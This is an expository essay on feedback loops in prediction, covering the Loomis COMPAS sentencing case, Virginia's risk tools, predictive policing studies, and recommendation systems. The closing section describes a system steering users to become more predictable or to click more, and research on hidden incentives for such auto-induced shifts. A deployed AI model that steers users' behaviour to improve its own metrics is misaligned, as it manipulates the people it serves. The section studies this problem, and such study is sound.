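The best-known legal challenge to a risk score came from Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

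The report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant) and the subject of a long dispute over racial bias. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that he was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years, although Khosrowi and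 van Basshuysen describe the sentence Loomis received as the maximum penalty.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process because Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, because the score described a group rather than him, and because it took his gender into account. An expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and could lead courts to overestimate a person's risk. The judge refused. He said he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

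In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge had given his COMPAS risk scores little or no weight. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing scores must warn them, among other things, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

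These rules are difficult to apply together, because the court also allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk people from prison. If a low score can keep one defendant out of prison, another with the same record may go to prison because their score is high. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid incarceration, even if the court says the score is not determinative.

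The judge's claim that the scores made no difference is not implausible. He didn't believe Loomis's account of the shooting, he treated the dropped charges as a serious aggravating factor, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that the judge considered only what he would have done without any score, not what he would have done with a different one. If he already thought Loomis was dangerous, the high score would have confirmed his opinion and having no score would have left it unchanged, but a low score might have made him reconsider.

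The 2023 draft presented this comparison as the right replacement for the judge's, while the published paper recommends both. Using both seems better. Comparing the sentence with the one Loomis would have received without a score shows what would change if Wisconsin stopped using COMPAS. Comparing it with the one he would have received under a different score shows how an error in the score could have harmed him.

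A judge's own account is weak evidence for either comparison. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, describes an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave fictitious cases to American federal judges. The defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics predicted the judges' decisions better than the case law did, yet the judges' written reasons cited only legal principles. Researchers therefore have to compare many defendants to learn how scores affect sentences.

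### How Virginia's judges responded

Virginia is an unusually good place to make such comparisons. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison places, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission built a risk tool for this purpose and introduced it statewide in July 2002. The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. If someone scored below a cutoff, the judge's form recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter stay in jail, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

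*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike, and the researchers found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, gender or recent convictions. A jump in sentences there is therefore good evidence that the recommendation caused it. The comparison shows what happens when the score is different, which is what Khosrowi and van Basshuysen wanted to know about Loomis.

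To find out what would have happened without any scores, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the tool was introduced. They also compared the change for people the tool covered with the change over the same period for people it did not cover. They repeated both comparisons for a separate tool, introduced in 2001, that allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with higher scores.

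| Comparison | Chance of jail or prison | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent offenders: just above the cutoff, compared with just below | 6 points higher | about 23% longer |
| Nonviolent offenders: with the tool, compared with without it | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Sex offenders: just above the lowest cutoff, compared with just below | 6 points higher | about 34% longer |
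| People convicted of rape: with the tool, compared with without it | 5 points lower | about 24% shorter |

Scores clearly affected individual sentences. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate a difference of about 1.75 months at the nonviolent tool's cutoff, where the average sentence was 10.7 months. The tool was meant to reduce imprisonment, but it did not do so overall. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as information too, becoming on average more lenient with people below the cutoff and harsher with people above it. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. This is the problem with the Wisconsin court's rules, since a tool meant only to keep low-risk people out of prison also led, on average, to longer sentences for the people with the highest predicted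 risk.

The sex-offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, but average sentences for rape fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as several judges told them, that a low score protects judges from blame if they are lenient and the person reoffends.

### Judges who ignore the scores

When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, Virginia's judges gave one in only 44% of cases. They also gave one to 16% of the people the tool had not recommended for it.

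Age explains much of the disagreement. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated five or more times. Judges have long regarded youth as a reason for mercy, and among people with the same score and guideline sentence, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23. Virginia judges were therefore especially likely to set aside a high score for a defendant like Terrell. The tool's introduction still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 percentage points.

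The effect on sentences also faded. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of recommended people who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have paid attention at first because the tool was new and they had just been trained on it, or they may have tried it and learned little from it. In a later survey, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

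Evidence from bail decisions supports the same conclusion. In a brief on reforms in Virginia and Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Studies of Kentucky by Stevenson and by Alex Albright found that racial disparities grew after the state adopted risk scores for bail, largely because judges in some regions used the tool more than judges in others. Pruss adds that Kentucky judges more often overrode a low score to set harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black. These judges trusted the tool selectively, which complicates the common worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over a person. In Virginia, the tool did not detectably change racial disparities statewide. But among the judges who responded to it most, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points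 relative to that of white defendants, though this estimate is imprecise.

Researchers can also test judges with invented cases. In one such study, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues found that showing practising judges risk assessments widened the gap between their sentences for poorer and richer defendants. Researchers control what the judges see in these studies, but nobody goes to prison as a result, and a judge may pay more attention to a score in a study than on a busy day in court.

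Risk scores change some sentences, and the size of the change depends on the judge, the defendant and how long the tool has been in use. An estimate from one state's first two years with a tool is therefore a poor guide to the tool's effect ten years later.

### Does prison make people more likely to reoffend?

Prison might make people more likely to reoffend. It separates them from their families, can damage their mental health and makes it harder to find work and housing afterwards. It also introduces them to other offenders, as happened to Terrell, and employers and neighbours hold their imprisonment against them. But people can't commit crimes outside prison while they are held there, and the experience may deter some of them from offending again.

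Comparing people sent to prison with people given probation can't show whether prison causes reoffending, because judges tend to imprison those they expect to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that compared otherwise similar defendants and found more reoffending among those who went to prison, and studies that found similar effects from short periods of detention before trial. However, researchers can account only for differences that appear in the records, and a judge may act on unrecorded signs of menace or remorse in the courtroom. One of the cited studies, by Lynne Vieraitis and colleagues, did not follow individual defendants. According to Laufer, it used about 30 years of data from 46 states and found that more imprisonment was associated with less crime, and more releases from prison with more crime.

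Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are harsher than others. Researchers can compare people assigned to harsh and lenient judges to estimate what prison does to defendants whose sentence depends on the judge. Even this method has given mixed results. Stevenson and Doleac report that Michael Mueller-Smith found evidence that incarceration increases crime, as did Anna Aizer and Joseph Doyle for juveniles, while Jeffrey Kling and Charles Loeffler did not. Evan Rose and Yotam Shem-Tov, who used cutoffs in sentencing guidelines instead of differences between judges, found no such effect either.

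Researchers may disagree partly because they count different outcomes. Laufer cites a study of people convicted of felonies in Michigan, in which David Harding and colleagues used random assignment to judges and found that a prison sentence made later imprisonment more likely. But a person can return to prison without committing a new crime. Avinash Bhati and Alex Piquero, whom Laufer also cites, found little sign that incarceration increases offending, and most returns to custody in their study were for violations such as breaking parole conditions. A 2009 review by Daniel Nagin and colleagues concluded that imprisonment either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

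### When the clock starts

The result also depends on whether researchers count from the sentence or from release. In an invented example, 100 people on probation commit 10 new offences a year between them. Another 100 similar people spend a year in prison, where they commit no offences against the public, and after release commit 12 a year. In the three years after sentencing, the probation group commits 30 offences and the prison group 24, so prison appears to reduce crime. In three years in the community, the probation group still commits 30 but the prison group commits 36, so prison appears to increase it. Both descriptions are correct, but counting from sentencing, the totals are equal after six years and the prison group's is higher from then on.

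People just above Virginia's cutoff received longer sentences than nearly identical people just below it, so comparing them also provides evidence about the effects of prison. Stevenson and Doleac tracked new charges from the date of sentencing, so their results include time in custody. Three years after sentencing, people just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to have faced a new felony charge, and after seven years they were still 6 points less likely. If prison had made these people substantially more dangerous after release, the gap should have closed or reversed by then. The slight narrowing is compatible with a small harmful effect after release, but on balance imprisonment reduced new charges.

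The estimate deserves some caution because crossing the cutoff sent only about six more people in every hundred to jail or prison. Even if incarceration prevented a new charge for all six, that would account for only 6 of the 8 points, and the rest would have to come from longer sentences for others or from chance. When Stevenson and Doleac counted new convictions instead of charges, they found no statistically significant effect. Still, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use the Virginia research to show that judges respond to scores, and its evidence on how prison then affects reoffending counts against a self-fulfilling effect.

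Laufer's results from Philadelphia point the other way. His thesis used court records of cases filed in 2011, before the city's judges used algorithms in sentencing. In 6,215 cases, each extra day of a person's maximum sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of later prison sentences, or about 47 days per extra year, counting up to two years after the earliest release date. He adjusted for differences in risk using each defendant's age, criminal record, seriousness of offence and reconstructed scores on the Public Safety Assessment. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug-dealing offence, the figure was 0.094 days per extra day.

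This is an association in court records, and judges did not assign the extra days at random. Laufer points out that they may have known things he could not include, such as a defendant's juvenile record. If judges gave longer sentences to people who were already more likely to reoffend, the same association could appear even if prison had no effect. Laufer also measured the length of later sentences, not the number of later crimes. Later sentences could be longer because probation officers watch former prisoners more closely, or because the next judge is harsher on someone who has already served a long sentence. The Virginia estimate accounts for differences between defendants much better, so it is stronger evidence about prison's effect on offending. Laufer's estimate is more relevant to whether one sentence leads to another, whatever the reason.

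### Combining the two effects

The average effect of a high score on reoffending, by this route, is the change in the chance of prison multiplied by the change in reoffending that prison causes. Suppose a high score raises a defendant's chance of prison by 10 percentage points, and prison raises the chance of reoffending by 5 points. Then

0.10 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points.

If prison instead lowers the chance of reoffending by 5 points, the high score lowers it by 0.5 points and is slightly self-defeating. The figure for prison's effect has to describe people whose sentence depends on the score, not prisoners in general. Someone convicted of murder will go to prison whatever the score is, so prison's effect on murderers is irrelevant to the score's effect.

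In Virginia, comparing new charges just above and just below the cutoff captures the whole effect of the score on later arrests, including through the sentence, so there is no need to multiply the separate effects. The comparison suggests that, in the tool's first two years, missing the low-risk label made defendants near the cutoff less likely to face new charges, so for them the prediction was self-defeating.

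Virginia's tool moved jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, but the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety. The main estimate in the 2019 version was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. A simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that letting an algorithm decide whom to detain before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. One possible explanation for Virginia's result is that judges were lenient toward the young, which kept many of the highest-scoring people out of prison. Another is that the scores predicted reoffending poorly. Given a randomly chosen person who reoffended and another who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the one who reoffended about 58% of the time, compared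 with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with additional data reached only 59%.

### What a small average can hide

If about 20% of people reoffend, a study would need roughly 100,000 people with high scores and 100,000 comparable people without them to reliably detect an effect of half a percentage point. Stevenson and Doleac used about 9,400 people to estimate sentences at the cutoff. If a study of that size found no effect, that would not be evidence against one this small.

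An average effect of half a point can also include large effects on a few people. Suppose a court gives 1,000 people high scores, and 100 of them go to prison who would otherwise have received probation. The score changes nothing for the other 900. If prison raises reoffending by 5 percentage points, five more of the 100 reoffend, or half a point across all 1,000. But that could be the net result of prison causing 15 people to reoffend, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling, and preventing 10 others from reoffending, which makes it self-defeating. Nobody can identify these people, because what they would have done on probation is unknown. All 100 were imprisoned because of their scores, including those whose later behavior was unaffected.

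The average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose prison raises the chance of reoffending by 20 points for 50 of the 100, who are first-time offenders, and lowers it by 10 points for the other 50, who have long records. The average is again a rise of 5 points. A court would want to keep the first-time offenders out of prison if it knew this, but from the average alone it would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

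### How one score affects the next

If Terrell avoids a life sentence at his next trial and later comes before a court again, his score will be higher because he now has a conviction for a violent crime. Such tools depend heavily on a person's history with the courts. Loomis's COMPAS report, for example, lists 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. An offence that an earlier score helped to cause counts towards the next score as part of the person's own record. This feedback loop can occur within one person's life without anyone retraining the model.

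A person's next risk score can rise after prison even if prison has no effect on their behaviour. Virginia's tool gave points for earlier incarceration as well as for earlier convictions, so someone whom a judge jailed partly because of a high score could receive more points at the next sentencing than an otherwise identical person who got probation for the same crimes. Close supervision can also raise the score, because officers who watch someone more carefully will find more violations. These are effects on measurement, since they change the record but not the person's behaviour.

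Aging in prison has the opposite effect. A 28-year-old who spends three years in prison comes out at 31 and no longer receives the 13 points that Virginia's tool added for being under 30. Losing those points outweighs the nine points the tool added for five or more earlier incarcerations. A long sentence may therefore lower a person's next score overall, depending on which facts the tool counts and how heavily it weights them.

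Laufer uses a mathematical model called Pólya's urn to study how repeated decisions build on each other. In its basic form, an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next time is two thirds instead of one half. Early draws permanently affect the mixture, so two urns that start identically can end up with very different mixtures. If red stands for a harsh decision and blue for a lenient one, two people with the same initial risk could end up with very different records because of how their first cases were decided.

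His own estimate from Philadelphia implies a weaker loop. If each day in prison leads to 0.129 further days, and each of those leads to 0.129 more, the total is 0.129 + 0.129² + 0.129³ and so on, or about 0.148 extra days per original day. A one-year sentence would eventually produce about 54 extra days. That is a substantial addition, but the effect would then die out, as it did in the probation groups where the feedback strength was below 1.

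A developer who builds the next version of a tool may see only part of this. Virginia's commission trained its nonviolent tool to predict new felony convictions within three years of a person's return to the community, because people in custody cannot reoffend outside. Data collected this way leave out the crimes that prison prevents during the sentence but include any that it causes after release. A model that doesn't account for the sentence will attribute those later crimes to the person's own characteristics. The bank's model made the same error with defaults that its interest rates had helped to cause.

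## Does predictive policing change crime or only the record of it?

Officers who watch a person on probation more closely find more violations, even if the person behaves no differently. Similarly, police who patrol a neighbourhood more heavily can record more crime there, even if no more crime occurs. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send patrols there. The best-known system, from the American company PredPol, divided a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and, for every shift, marked the boxes with the highest predicted crime.

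Predictive policing software learns from crimes the police have recorded, either because somebody reported them or because officers came across them. It directs patrols to places with many recent records. Officers there find drug offences, traffic violations and other incidents that nobody would have recorded if the officers had not been there, and these go into the data for the next forecast. In this way, the forecast changes how much crime the police record without changing how much people commit.

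Crime records can depend heavily on where police look. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their enforcement strategy. Marijuana smoking is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold in those nine years.

PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a box at time t is

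λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the box's constant background rate of crime, and the sum adds a contribution for each earlier incident in the box, recorded at time tᵢ. ω sets how fast that contribution fades, and θ is the expected number of further crimes that each incident sets off in the model. Every new record therefore raises the forecast for its box. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a 2026 survey of ethical problems in the field, repeats the objection to the earthquake analogy that police do not detect crime wherever it happens, as seismographs do with earthquakes.

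### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the records, A gets 60% of them. A patrol is equally likely to find an incident in either district, so on average 60% of the new records come from A. More data will not correct the error, because the department will keep sending about 60% of its patrols to A.

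If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, and each patrol finds one incident, then after 100 patrols A has 160 records and B still has 40. A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%. If crime halves in both districts, so that it takes two patrols to find one incident, the same 100 patrols add 50 records to A. Its share still rises from 60% to 73%, so crime appears to be concentrating in A even though it has fallen by half in both districts.

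*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes evenly and at random over a map and sent police to the ten top-ranked regions. Hot spots had formed after 48 days, but none formed when they removed the feedback. Sending patrols only to the top-ranked regions is realistic, because a department with few officers has to leave most places out.

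### Drug arrests in Oakland

To find out how far real police records depart from crime, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, people used drugs at fairly similar rates across the city. But West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

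Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It mostly flagged places where arrests already clustered. If police had followed it, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This result doesn't require a feedback loop, because the algorithm was only reproducing a pattern in old records. To study the loop, they simulated adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the additions into later forecasts. The forecasts increasingly concentrated predicted crime in the targeted places.

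No officer in Oakland patrolled according to these forecasts, and the 20% is an assumption. Lum's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), adds that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live, which will often be wrong for street dealing. According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), PredPol replied that it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its predictions. Isaac answers that he and Lum chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. He also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company predicted drug crime. The study is good evidence about what such an algorithm does with drug arrests, but much weaker evidence about burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

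### Ten per cent against eleven

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop with Pólya's urn, the model Laufer used for repeated court decisions. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. The colour drawn each day decides where the police patrol, and another ball of that colour is added only if they find a crime there.

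When the two districts have equal crime, A's share of the balls settles at a value that depends only on the starting balls and on luck. If A starts with 60 balls and B with 40, A's share will probably end up between 50% and 70%. If they start with 6 and 4, it could easily end up anywhere between 30% and 86%.

When crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually receive every patrol. Suppose B already has 60% of the records and so gets 60% of the patrols. Its share of new records is then 0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10), or about 62%. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, so it keeps gaining patrols. A fair division, in proportion to the crime rates, would give it only 52% of them.

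But this can take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 records, B's share typically reaches 60% only after about 14,000 recorded incidents, and 90% after more than three trillion. The example shows that the process tends toward the wrong result, but it doesn't show that a real department would reach it. The loop moves much faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software gives old records little weight, as PredPol's did.

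Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland using Lum and Isaac's data. Police had 609 records from one area and 379 from the other, and estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. The simulated police eventually sent every patrol there.

Their remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. In the example with 60 and 40 records, the department would keep 40% of the incidents its patrols found in A and 60% of those they found in B. Since 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6, the two districts would then add records at the same rate, and A's share would drift toward the correct 50%. In the simulations, this reweighting brought the urn to the right division of patrols, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. The method requires some patrols in both districts, because if every patrol goes to A, the department cannot learn from them how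 much crime there is in B.

Real systems also use incidents that residents report, which can come from places without patrols. If people in both Oakland areas report crime at the same rate, and their reports count as much as the incidents patrols find, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends about 60% of patrols to the first area. The correct share is 56.7%, and without reports the formula sends 100%. Reports weaken the loop considerably in this example, but only if the reporting rates are equal.

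### When victims decide what to report

Akpinar and colleagues dropped that assumption, using a survey of crime victims in Bogotá. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% in the district of Usaquén to 33% in two others. They simulated about six years of crime to match the survey and trained a model like PredPol's on only the reported crimes. Each day the model chose the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime, each covering one square kilometre.

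Usaquén received on average 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, although its residents were the most likely in the city to be victims of crime. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, received 126.1% of the number it should have had. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but these were often in the wrong cells because the survey couldn't show where within a district the unreported crimes had happened.

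Patrols don't affect the data in this simulation, so it shows an error in the records, not a feedback loop. But policing can change what people report. Isaac cites Steven Levitt's study of 26 American cities, in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites an estimate that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) summarises research suggesting that residents' willingness to report depends more on how just they think the police are than on how effective. More patrols could therefore raise reporting in one neighbourhood and lower it in another.

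Predictions can also be wrong because the data record where a crime was reported instead of where it happened. In Burbank, California, officers complained that PredPol sometimes directed them to a nearby police station after a surge in reports made there.

### When patrols prevent crime

Police departments buy these systems hoping that patrols will deter crime. If patrols do deter crime, the forecast changes behaviour and is self-defeating. A burglar who sees a patrol car and goes home leaves nothing to record, so the predicted rate for that area falls.

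Field trials have had mixed results on whether predictive policing reduces crime. Akpinar and colleagues report that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, run by the research organisation RAND, found no statistical evidence of less crime in the targeted places. A trial in Pittsburgh found that serious violent crime was 34% lower in temporary hot spots and 24% lower in chronic ones. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so arrests on those patrols can have added little to the crime record.

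The most detailed evidence from real PredPol boxes comes from an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglaries to the offences used in the day-shift forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) could compare boxes that officers received with boxes of similar predicted risk that they did not.

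Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per thousand boxes, or nearly 30%, with no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring areas. Calls about gunshots roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per thousand boxes. Jabri also found a less certain rise in recorded traffic incidents. The fall in serious crime probably reflects a change in behaviour, since victims report most burglaries and car thefts whether or not police are nearby. The rise in gunshot calls more likely reflects a change in what gets recorded, because officers in the area could hear shots and residents may be more willing to call when police are close.

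PredPol's data in this jurisdiction included gunshot calls, so part of the patrol-and-record loop was operating. But the fall in serious crime was five or six times larger, so on balance a patrol probably lowered the box's later forecasts. If the system had been trained on traffic stops, a patrol would have tended to raise them. Jabri had data on the boxes the software selected for patrol, but not on where officers actually went.

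Crime records are also unreliable when patrols deter crime. A model without data on the patrols may classify a street as safe when the patrols are keeping crime down there. The same problem applies to the hospital patients whom follow-up care kept at home.

### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested PredPol's method against their own crime analysts. The algorithm and the analysts each produced a daily map of 20 boxes to forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing which method had produced it. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

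*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between the trial's algorithm days and analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the algorithm had also picked boxes with more recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% on algorithm days against 14.9% on analyst days.

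This is evidence against a large, immediate change in who gets arrested when software replaces an analyst, but it is poor evidence about the feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so analysts could draw on whatever patrols had recorded on earlier algorithm days. A distortion that built up over months would therefore have affected both. Analysts also work from police records, so any bias they share with the algorithm would not show up in the comparison. And dividing arrests by recorded crime cannot distinguish a place with more crime from one where police record more of it.

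Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and could not tell whether arrests were already biased. Isaac objects that most of the arrests had nothing to do with the predicted crimes. In one division, over 41% were for offences such as loitering and drug possession. His reanalysis found a significant rise in arrests of Black people inside the boxes, but he ran the significance tests on arrests per 100,000 residents rather than the actual counts. In a division where only 3.4% of residents are Black, this makes a handful of arrests look like a large sample.

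Policing without a predictive algorithm may also create a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recent crimes cluster. PredPol detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and divided police most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. Both methods developed bias through feedback, but PredPol's bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last. In some scenarios the extra police went to White neighbourhoods. Feedback sends more police to the places with the most recorded crime, and the kinds of neighbourhood this affects may differ between Baltimore and Oakland. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the city's crimes, so it cannot show how inaccurate the records were at the outset.

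### Use since the trials

Almost sixty American cities used PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Predictive policing continued after that. Semsar and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Baltimore's police had used predictive models since about 2018, without first evaluating how they were likely to perform there over the long term.

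Some systems predict who will be involved in crime instead of where it will happen, a practice the European Union now partly bans. Chicago's police kept a list of people they thought likely to be involved in shootings. An evaluation by Jessica Saunders and colleagues, which Isaac describes, found that the list had no measurable effect on homicides. Officers seldom used it to protect the people on it but often used it to find suspects in unsolved shootings, which could increase arrests of listed people even if their behaviour stayed the same.

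The field evidence is older than the systems police use in 2026. The Los Angeles trial ended in January 2013, and Jabri's data end in March 2020. Neither study measured whether forecasts drifted away from true crime over years of retraining. Measuring this would require a count of crime that doesn't depend on the police, and victim surveys rarely provide one for areas as small as a patrol box. Akpinar and colleagues estimate that correcting the Bogotá forecasts cell by cell would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

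## Do recommendation systems change what people want?

A recommendation can add clicks to a user's record when the user's tastes haven't changed, just as extra patrols can add crimes to the police record when nobody is committing more of them. Platforms can't observe tastes directly, only clicks, viewing times and purchases, which depend partly on what the platform shows. A user whose record fills up with cooking videos may have liked cooking all along, clicked on whatever was at the top of the page, or come to like cooking by watching the videos.

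### Placement, records and tastes

People click more on items near the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this measured effect in a simulation by giving the nth item a weight of n^(−0.8), so the tenth item has about 16% of the weight of the first. Researchers can measure the effect on a real platform by showing the same item in randomly chosen positions and comparing the clicks. Placement changes what people do, but the change may disappear as soon as the item moves down the page.

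The clicks then become training data. A model that treats them as evidence of taste will overrate whatever the last model put at the top, and is likely to put the same things there again. This loop distorts the measurement of taste. Fybish and Susnjak describe a "model feedback loop" of this kind and distinguish it from an "individual feedback loop", in which decisions change the people they concern. To detect the distortion, researchers can compare a model trained on clicks from recommended lists with one trained on clicks from randomly ordered lists. In a simulation, they can also compare a repeatedly retrained model with a copy trained only once.

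Watching cooking videos may make someone want more of them. To show this, researchers have to randomly assign people to groups that get different recommendations, then measure what they want once those recommendations are gone. They could ask people what they want, or show every group the same randomly ordered menu some weeks later. More clicks on cooking videos during the experiment would not be enough, because people might click on them only because they were placed more prominently. Researchers also have to follow the same individuals. If a feed full of politics drives away everyone who dislikes politics, the remaining users will be more interested in politics on average, even if nobody's interests have changed.

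A platform can end the placement effect by moving the item and correct distorted records with better data, but neither step would restore tastes that exposure had already changed.

### Why steering can pay

Suppose a platform predicts how often a user will click on the cooking videos it offers, and displays them more prominently when the prediction is higher. Suppose also that the click rate is 0.4 + 0.55p, where p is the predicted rate. If the platform keeps retraining its model, the prediction settles near 0.89, with an average squared error of about 0.10. If the platform predicts 1 instead, the click rate rises to 0.95 and the error falls to 0.05. The error falls only because the platform has steered the user into being more predictable.

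A system trained to maximise clicks would also produce this result. But maximising accuracy and maximising clicks can require different policies. Suppose the same user has a slight interest in chess, with a click rate of 0.05 + 0.55p. Retraining settles near 0.11, again with an error of about 0.10. Predicting 0 lowers both the click rate and the error to 0.05, so a system trained only for accuracy would rank the chess videos low. A system trained to maximise clicks would promote them, because predicting 1 raises the click rate to 0.60. A real firm's potential gain from either method depends on its performative power, the largest average change it can cause in a population by changing its algorithm.

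These formulas don't show why the click rate changes. The user may be clicking on more cooking videos only because of where the platform places them, in which case the user's tastes are the same and the click rate would drop again on a neutral page. Or the platform may have changed the user's tastes, because months of cooking videos made them keener on cooking.

As in the probation example, the gain from steering appears only after deployment, so ordinary retraining doesn't find it. A system will exploit it only if its training somehow rewards later results.

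In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens. They call an incentive *hidden* if a system could do better by changing its own future data but its training method doesn't lead it to do so. Changing the training method can *reveal* the incentive even if the measure of success stays the same.

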